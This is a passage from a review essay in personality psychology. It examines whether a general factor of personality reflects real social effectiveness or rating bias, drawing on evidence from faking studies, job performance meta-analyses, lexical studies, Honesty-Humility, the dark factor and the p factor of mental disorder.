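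The data on work behaviour therefore fit both readings. The evidence for a skill would be stronger if applicants who exaggerated more, judged against their own later answers, also got better ratings from supervisors who had no part in hiring them. If they do no better than equally conscientious and agreeable colleagues, the exaggeration is probably just a response style.

### When nothing is at stake

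Faking can enlarge the general factor, but this does not show that faking produces it in ordinary research. Students told to fake have a goal that anonymous volunteers lack, so the factor may have a different cause in each group even if it looks the same.

The Australian data suggest that deliberate faking contributes little to the correlations between traits when nothing is at stake. Anglim and colleagues classified people as fakers if they scored clearly higher on at least two of four desirable traits in the first questionnaire than their later answers would predict. By this criterion, 30 per cent of applicants but only 3.5 per cent of volunteers were fakers, yet the volunteers' traits were almost as strongly correlated as the applicants'.

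The factor follows desirability closely even among volunteers. The items that loaded most strongly on the volunteers' first principal component were largely the ones that applicants inflated most (r = .87), and the loadings in the two groups were almost identical (r = .98). But socially effective people could truthfully agree with the same items, so we can't tell from this pattern whether the volunteers' answers were true. Anglim and colleagues leave the question open, but think a reasonable share of desirable responding in ordinary research probably reflects what people are really like.

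Nor can the comparison detect sincere self-flattery, which should be about as strong in confidential research as in a job application.

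## Whether the factor predicts behaviour that specific traits do not

Questionnaire answers can't show whether flattering self-descriptions are true, so supporters of the general factor also look at what people do. In their 2021 review, Van der Linden and colleagues argue that the factor is a real trait because it predicts how people fare at work and elsewhere, which an artefact such as bias or lying would be unlikely to do. There is good evidence that the factor predicts these outcomes, but an artefact can predict outcomes too.

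### How an artefact can predict performance

A general-factor score can predict behaviour even if bias is the only reason the trait scores correlate, because it is calculated from those scores and each contains real information about its trait. Take the earlier example of five unrelated traits whose scores each owe 30 per cent of their variance to the rater's liking for the person. Suppose that each real trait correlates .20 with job performance and that liking does not correlate with it. Each trait score then correlates √.70 × .20, or .167, with performance. The total of the five standardised scores has a variance of 11, so it correlates 5(.167)/√11, or .25, with performance.

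A structural model would be even more misleading. Each trait score would load .55 (√.30) on the general factor, and the model would estimate the factor's correlation with performance as .31 (.167/.55). The model would fit perfectly, but the factor in this example is liking, and its true correlation with performance is zero.

Bias can also have consequences of its own. For example, people who overrate themselves tend to make a good first impression, which could help them get a job or sell insurance.

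Scales of desirable responding, however, do not seem to predict much. The meta-analysis *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection* found that they did not predict job performance, school success or counterproductive behaviour (conduct that harms an employer or colleagues). This finding is awkward for both sides. A general factor that consisted only of what these scales measure would not predict job performance. But if high scores on the scales reflected real effectiveness, as supporters of the factor say, people with high scores should do better work.

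It also explains why controlling for desirable responding does not weaken the link between the general factor and job performance, a result that supporters often cite. Controlling for a variable unrelated to performance cannot lower the general factor's correlation with performance, and may raise it slightly. If a desirability scale correlates .40 with the general factor and zero with performance, controlling for it raises the correlation between the general factor and performance from .34 to .37 (.34/√(1 − .40²)).

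### Recorded outcomes and other people's opinions

The main evidence that the factor predicts outcomes comes from Pelt, van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *The general factor of personality and job performance*. They reanalysed earlier meta-analyses and estimated that the general factor correlates at .34 with various measures of performance, more strongly than any of the Big Five traits does.

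Van der Linden, Pelt and colleagues report in *Personality, personnel selection and job performance* that, after the usual corrections, the factor correlated .33 with supervisors' ratings of performance and .28 with objective measures (.19 and .14 uncorrected). Supervisors' ratings partly reflect how much they like the employee. If the factor predicted performance only because high scorers are likeable, it should predict ratings much better than objective measures, but the difference is small.

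A few studies have compared the general factor with particular events or counts. Sitser, van der Linden and Born (2013), in *Predicting Sales Performance Criteria With Personality Measures*, studied about 400 people who sold financial services for a multinational insurance company. The factor correlated .20 with the number of new customers they had gained, as reported by their managers. *General factors of personality in six datasets and a criterion-related validity study* used data on 21,754 people from the Netherlands armed forces and found the factor was related to dropping out of military training. The 2021 review also cites links with objectively measured delinquency and with the number of children Tsimane men have.

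These outcomes are harder to attribute to a rater's halo, but they may have affected how people rated themselves. The insurance staff completed the personality questionnaires in 2010, and the customer count was for 2009. Someone who has just had an excellent year may well describe themselves as more energetic and less anxious. Men in a small community may also think better of themselves because they have large families. Dropping out of training is better evidence in this respect if the recruits completed the questionnaires beforehand.

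In other studies, the outcome is someone's opinion of the person. For *The General Factor of Personality (GFP) Relates to Other Ratings of Character* (Van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and colleagues, 2014), supervisors rated the integrity of 167 people during a four-month course with the Dutch military police. General factors from three questionnaires correlated with these ratings. This could mean that high scorers are honest, or only that supervisors overrate the honesty of trainees they find charming.

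Popularity is different because it consists of other people's opinions, so the raters' liking is the outcome itself. Sitser and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents who scored high on the general factor were more popular with their peers and seemed more likeable to them, as the social effectiveness view predicts.

### Removing the factor from a trait

Pelt and colleagues also found that the correlation between extraversion and job performance fell from .15 to −.01 once they removed the general factor. (The summary of work outcomes reports this drop for emotional stability, but its table gives .15 for extraversion and .13 for emotional stability.) The 2021 review takes this to mean that most of the link between extraversion and performance is due to the general factor.

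But arithmetic alone can produce a drop like this, even when the traits have no common cause. Suppose five standardized traits are uncorrelated and each correlates .15 with performance. Their total has a variance of 5, so it correlates 5(.15)/√5, or .335, with performance. Each trait correlates 1/√5, or .447, with the total. The product of these two correlations is .15, so controlling for the total leaves no correlation between any of the traits and performance.

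If some traits predict performance better than others, controlling for their total score leaves the better predictors with positive correlations and the others with negative ones. This must happen when the total weights standardised traits equally, because the traits' remaining covariances with performance add up to zero. *Beyond metacognition* (Wu, 2024) describes two studies of leadership in which most of the Big Five lost their significant correlations once researchers controlled for the general factor, and some changed sign. Wu infers that the factor is the "root reason" for these correlations. But controlling for the total of any five useful predictors would have the same effect, so neither result is evidence of a common cause.

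### Why one score cannot beat five

Researchers measure incremental validity by adding predictors to a regression in steps. In one analysis, Pelt and colleagues entered the general factor first. It explained 10.2 per cent of the variance in job performance, and the Big Five then added only 2.4 per cent. The order matters because the first predictor's share includes any variance that later ones could also explain. If the Big Five are entered first, a general-factor score calculated from them explains no additional variance.

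A general-factor score is a weighted sum of the five traits, so it can't predict an outcome better than a regression on those traits in the same data. The regression finds the weights that predict best out of all possible sets, including the score's. The score may do better in a new sample, because regression weights from a small sample partly reflect chance.

Yet the published estimate for the general factor is higher than any the five traits can produce. The table shows this for overall job performance, using corrected correlations with performance from the same summary and corrected correlations among the traits from the 2010 meta-analysis.

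| Predictor | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Total of the five traits, equally weighted | .22 |
| Conscientiousness alone | .27 |
| Five traits with the best possible weights | .28 |
| General factor, as the structural model estimates it | .31 |

The last value is a correlation with an unobserved variable. The model treats what is specific to each trait as error in measuring the general factor, then estimates how well the factor would predict performance without that error. Nobody can give an applicant a score on that variable. An employer who added up the five trait scores would predict performance less well than one who used conscientiousness alone.

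Estimates for particular jobs can be even harder to interpret. For professionals, the summary gives a correlation of .29 between the general factor and performance, although openness and extraversion each correlated −.11 with performance. An equally weighted total of the five traits would correlate only .04 with it.

Sitser and colleagues found that the general factor explained 4 per cent of the variance in supervisor-rated performance, compared with 7 per cent for the Big Five and 11 per cent for 13 narrow traits from another questionnaire. For new customers, the figures were 4, 10 and 14 per cent. Part of the increase is chance, since 13 predictors unrelated to the outcome would explain about 3 per cent in a sample of 400. In their table, entrepreneurial focus (.26) and creativity (.23) correlated more strongly with new customers than the general factor did (.20), although Sitser and colleagues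 write that the general factor predicted new customers better than all of the narrow traits did.

Narrow traits can add information because parts of the same broad trait may relate differently to performance. *Hierarchical Representations of the Five-Factor Model of Personality in Predicting Job Performance* (Judge, Rodell and colleagues, 2013) meta-analysed 410 samples totalling 406,029 people. It related job performance to the 30 narrow traits of the NEO-PI-R, then to ten broader groups and to the Big Five. The results supported this hierarchy, and particularly the importance of the 30 narrow traits. Among the insurance staff, for instance, people higher in social boldness had fewer new customers than others who were equal on the remaining narrow traits. An extraversion score would hide this relationship, and a general-factor score would hide even more.

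Broad scores still have practical advantages. They usually combine more items, which makes them more reliable, and they suit broad outcomes such as overall job performance, which is a mixture of many behaviours. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which a combination of conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability predicted performance better than any single Big Five trait. Those three traits make up Stability, so even this result doesn't require a factor that combines all five.

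### Do outcomes follow the loadings?

There is a better test of whether a common cause explains the predictions. If the general factor is the only reason the traits predict an outcome, then

correlation between a trait and the outcome = the trait's loading × the factor's correlation with the outcome

Traits that load equally on the general factor should therefore predict any outcome equally well. The first row of the table gives the loadings derived from the corrected correlations in the 2010 meta-analysis. The other rows give corrected correlations from the summary of work outcomes, with the signs for counterproductive behaviour reversed so that higher values mean better conduct.

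| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading on the general factor | .42 | .63 | .58 | .57 | .61 |
| Overall job performance | .07 | .27 | .15 | .13 | .13 |
| Leadership | .24 | .28 | .31 | .08 | .24 |
| Avoiding counterproductive behaviour | .08 | .35 | .03 | .44 | .26 |

Extraversion and agreeableness have almost the same loading on the general factor, and they predict overall job performance about equally well. But extraversion predicts leadership much better than agreeableness does, and the reverse is true for good conduct. A single common cause can't produce both patterns.

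Findings on academic performance also fit badly with an explanation based on the general factor alone. In *Big five personality traits and performance*, which combined the results of more than 50 meta-analyses, conscientiousness correlated .28 with academic performance and .20 with job performance, while extraversion correlated −.01 with academic performance and .14 with job performance. If only the general factor were responsible, both traits should have correlated more strongly with the same kind of performance.

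Two broad traits, Stability and Plasticity, fit some of these results better than a single general factor does. *Personality and its Impacts across the Behavioral Sciences* (Wilmot, 2017) reviewed 167 meta-analyses and found that Stability was the strongest predictor of counterproductive behaviour and Plasticity the strongest predictor of leadership. Most outcomes depended on at least two or three traits.

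A supporter could reply that specific traits also affect behaviour, so correlations need not be exactly proportional to the traits' loadings on the general factor. This is fair, but some of the departures would have to be large. In the summary, the general factor has an estimated correlation of −.47 with counterproductive behaviour. Extraversion, with a loading of .58, should then correlate about −.27 with it, but the actual correlation is −.03. Whatever is specific to extraversion would have to encourage misconduct enough to cancel most of the expected correlation. That could be true, since outgoing people may also take more risks, but the single explanation would then lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

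The sales data allow the same check within one sample. Openness had the lowest loading on the general factor (.57) but the highest correlation with new customers (.28), which was still .21 when Sitser and colleagues controlled for the general factor. Agreeableness loaded .67 but correlated −.02 with new customers. The five traits' correlations with supervisors' ratings followed the loadings more closely and ranged from .10 to .22.

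Wu's data come closer to the expected pattern. In a reanalysis of questionnaires from 985 school students in Guangzhou, openness loaded only .11 on the general factor and correlated .13 with how well students said they adapted to learning. The other four traits loaded between .55 and .67 on the factor and correlated between .26 and .52 with adaptation. But the students described both their own personalities and their own study habits, so a general tendency to describe oneself favourably would produce much the same result.

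Even perfect proportions would not establish a common cause if one person rated all the traits, because the example of traits linked only by liking also fits them perfectly. The evidence would be much stronger if independent raters judged different traits, their ratings correlated, and each trait predicted recorded outcomes in proportion to its loading. Sitser and colleagues' partial correlations test part of this, but only with self-ratings. Informants' ratings would also help with prediction. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones, which found that such ratings predict job performance substantially better than self-ratings do, and that they improve the prediction even when self-ratings are already available.

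## Whether moral character is separate from general positivity

The general factor could predict popularity and good sales figures without having much to do with moral character, because neither requires honesty. "Brilliant" and "decent" are both compliments, but plenty of brilliant people are not decent. If descriptions of people distinguish these two kinds of praise, combining them into a single good-versus-bad score hides information that most people would want about a colleague or a spouse.

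### The words that psychologists left out

The Big Five came from the lexical method, which assumes that people coin words for the differences between people that matter to them. Researchers take a representative set of common descriptive words from a dictionary, ask people to rate themselves or an acquaintance on each, and factor-analyze the ratings. They select the words separately for each language, because a translated questionnaire would carry over the structure of the original language.

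Saucier (2009) explains in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* that many of these studies excluded words for passing emotions (sad, angry) and for effects on other people (charming, dangerous), as well as strongly evaluative words (stupid, wicked, outstanding). The researchers wanted words for lasting patterns of behaviour, and "wicked" doesn't describe any particular behaviour. They also worried that extreme words would form their own factors just because they are extreme. Saucier replies that people can see these qualities in how someone behaves, and that researchers shouldn't discard the words before finding out what they predict.

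The excluded words are especially relevant to the general factor. If people judge each other on one dimension from good to bad, purely evaluative words should be its best markers.

Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller kept these words in a 1987 American study and found seven factors. Four closely resembled extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and a fifth, conventionality, was related to low openness. The other two were new, and Tellegen and Waller called them Positive Valence (outstanding, impressive) and Negative Valence (wicked, cruel). Almagor, Tellegen and Waller repeated the study with 252 Hebrew words (*The Big Seven Model*, 1995), and Benet-Martinez and Waller repeated it with 299 Spanish words and 894 students (*Further evidence for the cross-cultural generality of the Big Seven Factor model*, 1997). Both studies found Positive and Negative Valence again,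 although Saucier thinks they only partly support the seven factors as a whole.

### Outstanding is not the opposite of wicked

Positive Valence runs from ordinary to outstanding, and Negative Valence is a separate factor that runs from decent to wicked. Someone can therefore be ordinary and decent, or outstanding and corrupt. If goodness were a single dimension, "outstanding" and "wicked" would be at opposite ends of one factor.

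Two factors can still be correlated, which a rotation like Digman's would hide. Correlations between scale scores are better evidence. Saucier compared eight studies in seven languages that had kept evaluative words, and grouped 100 recurring words by how often they appeared on the same factor, which produced six groups. The most typical words in the Negative Valence group were cruel, corrupt, disgusting and wicked. The Positive Valence words joined words for intellect and creativity in a group he called Originality/Talent. He then scored 520 people from an Oregon community on all six groups, using their self-ratings. The table gives the size of the correlations, ignoring sign. Resiliency means freedom from fear and gloom.

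| | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Resiliency | Extraversion | Negative Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Valence | .34 | .43 | .33 | .21 | – |
| Originality/Talent | .05 | .06 | .20 | .31 | .00 |

People's ratings of their own talent (Originality/Talent) were unrelated to their ratings of how cruel or corrupt they were (Negative Valence). This is difficult to explain if one overall opinion of oneself influences every answer, although the talent scale also contains fairly neutral words such as "intellectual", which may have weakened its correlations. The two kinds of self-enhancement could also explain the result, because egoistic self-enhancement would raise scores on Originality/Talent and moralistic self-enhancement would lower scores on Negative Valence.

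Saucier accepts that researchers can extract a single factor from a set of trait words. In language after language, that factor contrasts socially desirable qualities with undesirable ones. He puts it at the top of his hierarchy but expects it to be less informative than the six dimensions below it.

Words for a person's effect on others also form two factors. In *The Structure of Social Effects* (2010), Saucier analysed peers' ratings on words such as "charming" and "annoying". One factor was how much pleasure a person gives others, and the other was how much pain. If raters had only been expressing how much they liked someone, "charming" and "annoying" should have been at opposite ends of a single factor. The two factors may well be negatively correlated, but raters seem to know people who are both charming and annoying.

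### Could careless answers create Negative Valence?

Few people describe themselves as evil, and this causes a statistical problem. Suppose that 1,000 people tick the words that apply to them, and that nobody seriously considers themselves evil or corrupt. However, 20 people are not paying attention and tick half of the words at random. About ten will then tick "evil", ten will tick "corrupt" and five will tick both. The correlation between the two words is

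(.005 − .01 × .01)/(.01 × .99) = .49

These 20 people would hardly affect the correlation between two words that half the sample ticks. A factor made of rarely chosen words could therefore reflect carelessness or a taste for provocative answers rather than character.

Saucier's main reply is that the words, besides being rare and extreme, are about violating other people's rights and trust. People who chose them also scored lower on an honesty scale made from much milder words (r = .55). Negative Valence was also the best predictor of lawbreaking, such as shoplifting and assault, which the Oregon participants reported about 11 years after most of the word ratings. Careless answering could also produce this link, but only if the same people were careless on both occasions.

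Informant ratings are a stronger reply to the concern about careless responding, because one person's carelessness cannot make another person's ratings agree with theirs. *Exploring the nature of evaluative person descriptors through scale development* (2008) describes a questionnaire that measures Positive Valence, Depravity and Oddity. Scores were about as stable over time as Big Five scores. Self-ratings agreed better with informants' ratings on Depravity and Oddity than on Positive Valence. Positive Valence is therefore more like a private opinion of oneself, while Depravity seems to describe something others can see.

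### Honesty-Humility

Moral words also formed a factor in studies that had excluded the most evaluative words. In a 1994 study of Hungarian, a five-factor solution did not match the Big Five, and the results pointed to six factors. Studies of Italian and French gave similar results. In 2004 Ashton and colleagues compared eight studies in seven languages, including Korean and Polish, and found the same six factors in most of them. "Honest" was the most common word on the sixth factor, followed by "sincere" and "hypocritical". This factor became Honesty-Humility in the HEXACO model.

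The six factors are not equally clear in every study. Saucier notes that Ashton and colleagues included only studies that had already shown the six-factor pattern. In a later comparison of 13 lexical studies, matching factors had an average congruence of .75, well below the usual standard of .95, although five-factor structures did no better. In the studies that kept evaluative words, honesty was usually replaced by Negative Valence, which Saucier treats as a more extreme version of the same trait. This is plausible but uncertain, because Negative Valence correlated almost as strongly with Big Five agreeableness (.52) as with honesty.

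In *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021) describe people with low scores on the HEXACO scale as those who flatter others to get favours, are willing to cheat or steal, enjoy displaying wealth and feel entitled to privileges. In the HEXACO model, agreeableness is mainly about patience and forgiveness, so someone can be mild-tempered and still dishonest.

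Honesty is still related to the general factor. In the Oregon sample, it correlated .47 with agreeableness, .37 with conscientiousness, .34 with resiliency, .25 with extraversion and .05 with Originality/Talent. If all the correlations run in the desirable direction, a single factor fitted to these six scales has loadings of about .70 for resiliency, .62 for both honesty and agreeableness, and .22 for Originality/Talent, which makes honesty one of the better markers of a general factor in these self-descriptions.

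Some of this could reflect evaluation, since the same people gave all the ratings. The links also seem weaker in HEXACO questionnaires, where Ashton and colleagues found uncorrelated markers of all six traits.

### Who cheats for five euros

Self-reported honesty needs a check against behaviour, because dishonest people can claim to be honest. In a typical cheating experiment, participants roll a die or toss a coin in private and earn a few euros if they report a particular result. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but the experimenters know how often the winning result should occur. If its probability is *p*, and a proportion *d* of people are prepared to lie, then

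share of people who report a win = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*

In one study with a winning probability of .25, half of the participants reported a win. So *d* was (.50 − .25)/.75, or one third.

Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, applied this method to 5,002 responses from 16 studies and estimated that 26 per cent of people were prepared to lie. Each additional standard deviation of Honesty-Humility went with roughly half the odds of lying (an odds ratio of .53, with a 95 per cent interval of .47 to .60). Among people one standard deviation below average on the trait, 38 per cent were prepared to lie, compared with 15 per cent of those one standard deviation above. None of the other five HEXACO traits had a noteworthy relation to lying, although extraverts, if anything, lied slightly more.

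The Big Five results, from 1,650 responses, are more directly relevant to the general factor. An odds ratio below 1 means people high in the trait cheated less.

| | Trait alone | Controlling for Honesty-Humility and the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .80 | .79 |
| Conscientiousness | .85 | .94 |
| Extraversion | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Agreeableness | .75 | .97 |
| Neuroticism | 1.18 | 1.14 |

Among the Big Five, only agreeableness had a clear link to cheating by itself, and this disappeared once Honesty-Humility was in the model. Combining these figures with the observed correlations from the 2010 meta-analysis gives an odds ratio of roughly .79 for an equally weighted total of the Big Five. People high on the general factor probably cheat a little less, but Honesty-Humility predicts cheating far better.

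The modesty items predicted cheating about as well as the fairness items did (odds ratios of .64 and .63), and each of the trait's four parts improved the prediction when Heck and colleagues used them all together. This counts against the objection that the questionnaire almost asks people whether they cheat, as in an item about stealing a million dollars if one could never get caught. The link was also no weaker in studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, so participants were not just trying to be consistent with their earlier answers.

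These results also show that many people who cheat describe themselves as less honest when nothing depends on their answers. They would probably be less candid with an employer, given how much job applicants raise their Honesty-Humility scores. The experiments involve small sums and a single opportunity, so they are weaker evidence about large frauds, which need planning and other people's trust.

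### The charming exploiter

A financial adviser who is charming, calm and diligent, but who cheats clients whenever it seems safe, would score high on extraversion, emotional stability and conscientiousness. Clients who had not yet noticed the cheating would also rate the adviser high on agreeableness. Together, these scores would put the adviser near the top of the general factor, even though an accurate score on Honesty-Humility would be very low.

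If honesty correlates .62 with the general factor, as in the Oregon data, and both are normally distributed, about 29 per cent of people who are above average on the general factor are below average in honesty.

Paulhus and Klaiber (2020) note that narcissism's strongest links in the Big Five are with extraversion and openness, both of which are desirable. Machiavellianism (a manipulative, cynical approach to others) is associated with neuroticism and low agreeableness, and psychopathy is linked to all five traits. These three traits, known as the Dark Triad, differ in their Big Five links, but all correlate negatively with a single factor in the HEXACO model, Honesty-Humility. In a sample of 164 people, Lee and Ashton (2004) found correlations with this factor of −.72 for psychopathy, −.57 for Machiavellianism and −.53 for narcissism.

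The social effectiveness view allows for capable fraudsters, so the adviser is not a counterexample to it. But the view doesn't easily explain why honesty loads on the general factor at all, since skill at reaching social goals doesn't make anyone modest or fair. Supporters could say that cheats are eventually found out, so effective people learn to be honest. The halo explanation is simpler, because raters tend to assume that people they like, including themselves, are honest.

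People also seem to have different faults in mind when they judge themselves and their friends. In *Personality evaluated*, participants and their friends named the participants' best and worst traits. They named similar kinds of best traits, but for the worst traits, participants put more emphasis on emotional instability and friends put more on a lack of concern for others. The low end of the general factor combines both faults, although emotional instability mainly troubles the person who has it, while a lack of concern mainly troubles other people.

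### Do bad traits form a single factor?

The best evidence that badness is a single trait comes from research on the dark factor, or D, which Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018) introduced. They define D as a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while accepting, ignoring or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. Like Rushton, they model their factor on general intelligence, and they treat each malevolent trait as a particular form of D.

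Moshagen and colleagues fitted a bifactor model to questionnaires on nine traits, including egoism, psychopathy, sadism, spitefulness and psychological entitlement, and found a general factor, D. So people who feel entitled to more than others also tend to be more spiteful and more willing to manipulate. D also extends beyond dishonesty, since it correlated −.45 with HEXACO agreeableness and −.32 with conscientiousness.

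Few people agree that hurting others would be exciting, so careless answers could inflate D, as they could Negative Valence. Horsten and colleagues reduced this risk in later studies by removing people who failed attention checks or answered too fast. In one study, they excluded 44 of the 552 people who passed the attention check, and D still correlated .82 with low Honesty-Humility.

But D is not the low end of the general factor of personality. Moshagen and colleagues chose traits that involve gaining at other people's expense, so it is not surprising that these traits correlate. Their result doesn't imply that selfish people are also anxious, shy or unimaginative.

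Critics question whether D is new. Hodson and colleagues, including the two developers of the HEXACO model, reported in 2018 that the common core of the Dark Triad shared up to 90 per cent of its variance with low Honesty-Humility. Flakus (2025), in *The dark core and honesty-humility*, again found a nearly perfect relation among 677 people, but also some evidence that the two correlate differently with other variables.

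Horsten and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the 2018 paper on D, compared D with low Honesty-Humility in four studies with more than 2,500 participants. Their measures of D covered more traits than the Dark Triad, and the overlap was smaller, at about 66 per cent of the variance. The table shows how strongly each was related to other measures, with signs reversed where needed so that higher values mean worse conduct or attitudes. The correlations are estimates corrected for measurement error.

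| | D | Low Honesty-Humility |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for admiration | .58 | .74 |
| Distrust of others | .47 | .27 |
| Callousness | .86 | .54 |
| Lack of concern for others' feelings | .76 | .41 |
| Giving up money so that a stranger gets less | .13 | .19 |

The differences in the first four rows are all statistically significant, so D and low Honesty-Humility are not interchangeable. But some of these differences follow from the definitions. The D questionnaire contains an item about feeling sorry for upsetting people, so it is bound to correlate strongly with a callousness scale. Low Honesty-Humility includes greed and a sense of superiority, which are both close to a desire for admiration.

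Only the last row is based on behaviour. Participants divided points worth real money between themselves and a stranger, and could give up some of their own to reduce the stranger's share. D predicted this spiteful choice no better than Honesty-Humility did, and neither measure improved prediction beyond the other. Horsten and colleagues had expected D to predict it better, because low Honesty-Humility is about personal gain and spite can be costly. They suggest that people may not find harming a stranger satisfying enough to give up money for it when they cannot see the stranger's reaction.

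Other researchers divide bad character differently. Scholz (2022), in *Beyond low Agreeableness*, links mainly emotional forms of antagonism to low Big Five agreeableness, mainly behavioural forms to low Honesty-Humility and mainly cognitive forms to D. In a separate paper, Horsten tests another proposal, that D is the low end of a broad blend of agreeableness, honesty and altruism. All these proposals are about how people treat others, so a shy, nervous and unimaginative person could still have an excellent character under any of them.

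## The same dispute over a general factor of mental disorder

Researchers who study mental disorders have also found a general factor, which they extract from the correlations among symptoms. They call it the p factor, after g, the general factor of intelligence. People who score high on it have more symptoms of almost every kind, from panic attacks to fighting. The arguments about it closely resemble those about the general factor of personality, but the data are better in that hospitals and courts record diagnoses and convictions. Researchers can use these records to study the p factor in whole populations without asking anyone to describe themselves.

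### From overlapping diagnoses to one factor

About half of the people who meet the criteria for one psychiatric diagnosis also meet those for another, an overlap psychiatrists call comorbidity. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, a 2025 review by Erik Pettersson, reports that comorbidity is high in clinical diagnoses, questionnaires and community interviews alike. The interviews matter because doctors are more likely to notice a second disorder in people already being treated for one. Pettersson had earlier used sets of four adjectives to argue that the general factor of personality is mostly evaluation, but he defends the p factor, the general factor of mental disorder.

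Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2023) recount in *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* how comorbidity led to the idea of a general factor. Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt work on the Dunedin Study, which has followed about 1,000 people born in the New Zealand city of Dunedin in 1972 and 1973. In the 1990s they found that a model with a single factor fitted data on ten common disorders badly. A model with two correlated factors fitted better, with one factor for internalizing disorders such as depression and phobias and another for externalizing disorders such as drug dependence. When the participants reached 38, the researchers added psychotic symptoms and found a third factor, thought disorder. The correlations among the three factors ranged from about .5 to .8.

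Three broad factors should give a general factor a firmer basis than Stability and Plasticity do, because three correlations are enough to determine three loadings. If the correlations are .5, .6 and .8, for example, the loadings are .61, .82 and .98. But a loading of .98 makes the general factor almost identical to one of the broad factors, and if the .6 were .65, that loading would be 1.02, which is impossible. Caspi and Moffitt ran into some such problem, since their higher-order model had no unique solution. They fitted a bifactor model instead, as Benjamin Lahey's team had meanwhile done with American data.

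*The p Factor* (2014), by Caspi, Moffitt and colleagues, reported that a general factor explained the disorders better than the three correlated factors alone. People who scored high on the general factor had more impaired lives, more relatives with mental disorders, worse childhoods and poorer brain function early in life.

### What the factor might be

Researchers have read the p factor in four main ways:

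- It is a shared liability, something that raises a person's risk of every disorder. Caspi and Moffitt (2018), in *All for One and One for All*, argue that one dimension can measure liability, comorbidity, persistence and severity, with thought disorder at the extreme.
- It is a temperament, either a tendency to strong negative emotions or a tendency to act rashly on emotions of any kind.
- It is impairment. Most disorders disrupt work and relationships, so the factor would be a consequence that disorders have in common rather than their cause.
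- It is an artefact, which comes from reporters' overall opinion of a person or from the bifactor model.

*Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023) compared five substantive theories in one sample of 1,833 adults: the two temperaments, impairment, disordered thinking and low cognitive functioning. Pettersson counts it among the studies that lean toward impulsivity.

The impairment reading is close to the social effectiveness view of personality. In *Personality dimensions emerging during adolescence and young adulthood*, Polek, Jones and colleagues (2018) analysed answers to 116 questions about impulsive, antisocial, narcissistic and similar traits from 2,443 people aged 14 to 25. The general factor accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in total scores, and its markers included distrust of friends, unease with strangers and coldness. Polek and colleagues interpret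 it as the severity of a person's social impairment. Hengartner and colleagues use similar findings on personality disorders to support the social effectiveness view, since people who score low on the general factor of personality should have these problems. However, the markers are also unflattering self-descriptions, so anyone with a low enough opinion of themselves would agree with most of them.

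### Does the statistical model create it?

Ashley Watts and colleagues, among the factor's main critics, object that a bifactor model will fit almost any set of positively correlated symptoms. Caspi and colleagues accept that measures of fit tend to favour bifactor models, but say that researchers have confused the model with the idea of p. They compared several models of the symptoms that 18-year-olds reported in a study of 2,232 British twins. The p factor performed much the same in each, including in its relations to genes, family history and childhood adversity. This answers the objection that p exists only in bifactor models. But they fitted every model to the same correlations, so the comparison could not show what caused those correlations.

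Watts and colleagues also argue that the factor changes too much from study to study. In 11 studies that used one family of child questionnaires, the loadings of three central scales ranged from .17 to .87. When they removed one scale at a time from an analysis of 2,498 children, some of the new general factors barely resembled the original, with congruences as low as .11.

Pettersson replies that the eight lowest loadings all came from a single Dutch dataset, in which researchers had combined reports by parents, teachers and others in one model. He repeated the removal test in ten other datasets and found congruences of .97 or higher. Congruence tends to be high when all the loadings are positive, but the correlations between the sets of loadings were mostly high too. The exception was a sample of psychiatric outpatients, in which one correlation was only .31.

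Of 14 diagnoses in 909,699 Swedish adults, depression (.79) and anxiety (.77) loaded highest on the general factor, and eating disorders (.47) loaded lowest. Pettersson reversed the order, so that eating disorders loaded .79 and depression .47, and recalculated everyone's scores. The new scores correlated .93 with the old ones. Across eight samples and two kinds of model, the average correlation was .87.

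So disagreement about the loadings makes little difference to who gets a high score. For the same reason, the loadings are a poor guide to what the factor is. Researchers have often inferred its nature from the disorders that load highest. They would explain a factor differently if eating disorders loaded highest than if depression did, although both factors rank people in nearly the same order.

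Pettersson also estimated the correlation between the general factor and a simple count of nine diagnoses in Swedish registers. It was .57, so the factor accounts for about a third of the variance in the count (.57² = .32). In the questionnaire study by Polek and colleagues, the share was .80. Part of the difference arises because this share rises with the number of items and because a yes-or-no diagnosis contains less information than a scale. Having one person answer every question may also contribute.

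### Parents, teachers and trained judges

The manual of the Child Behavior Checklist, a widely used questionnaire about children's problems, gives correlations between total scores from children, parents and teachers. They average .54 and range from .21 to .80, depending on who the two reporters are. If reporters' private opinions caused the whole factor, these correlations would be close to zero.

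Agreement about separate traits could explain a good part of such a correlation with the Big Five, but it explains less here because there are more scales and they correlate more strongly. Suppose a questionnaire has four internalizing and four externalizing scales, all standardized. In one reporter's answers, scales correlate .60 within each group and .25 between the groups, and two reporters' scores for the same scale correlate .50. Each reporter's total has a variance of 8 + 24(.60) + 32(.25), or 30.4. If reporters agreed only about separate scales, their totals would correlate 8(.50)/30.4, or .13. If the correlations within the two groups were also real, this would rise to .37, and if all the correlations were real, to .50.

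On these assumptions, a factor common to all the symptoms would produce a value close to the average of .54. The lowest value, .21, could occur without such a factor, and the highest probably reflects some shared opinion.

Watts and colleagues tested this more directly in three samples of children, with reports from the child, a parent and a teacher on the same 18 symptoms. The general factor shrank once they adjusted for who was reporting. They could not tell whether the reporters were biased or had seen the child in different places. The same difficulty arises when parents and friends rate a student's personality.

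Pettersson therefore turned to an older study in which 940 people spent one to three days at a research institute in California. Between five and eight judges watched each person in interviews, in group discussions and at meals, then rated them on 100 descriptions. Pettersson averaged the judges' ratings, which with six judges reduces the variance from each judge's private opinion to a sixth. The table shows how some of the descriptions loaded on the first principal component.

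| Description | Loading |
|---|---|
| Fearful | .77 |
| Hostile | .51 |
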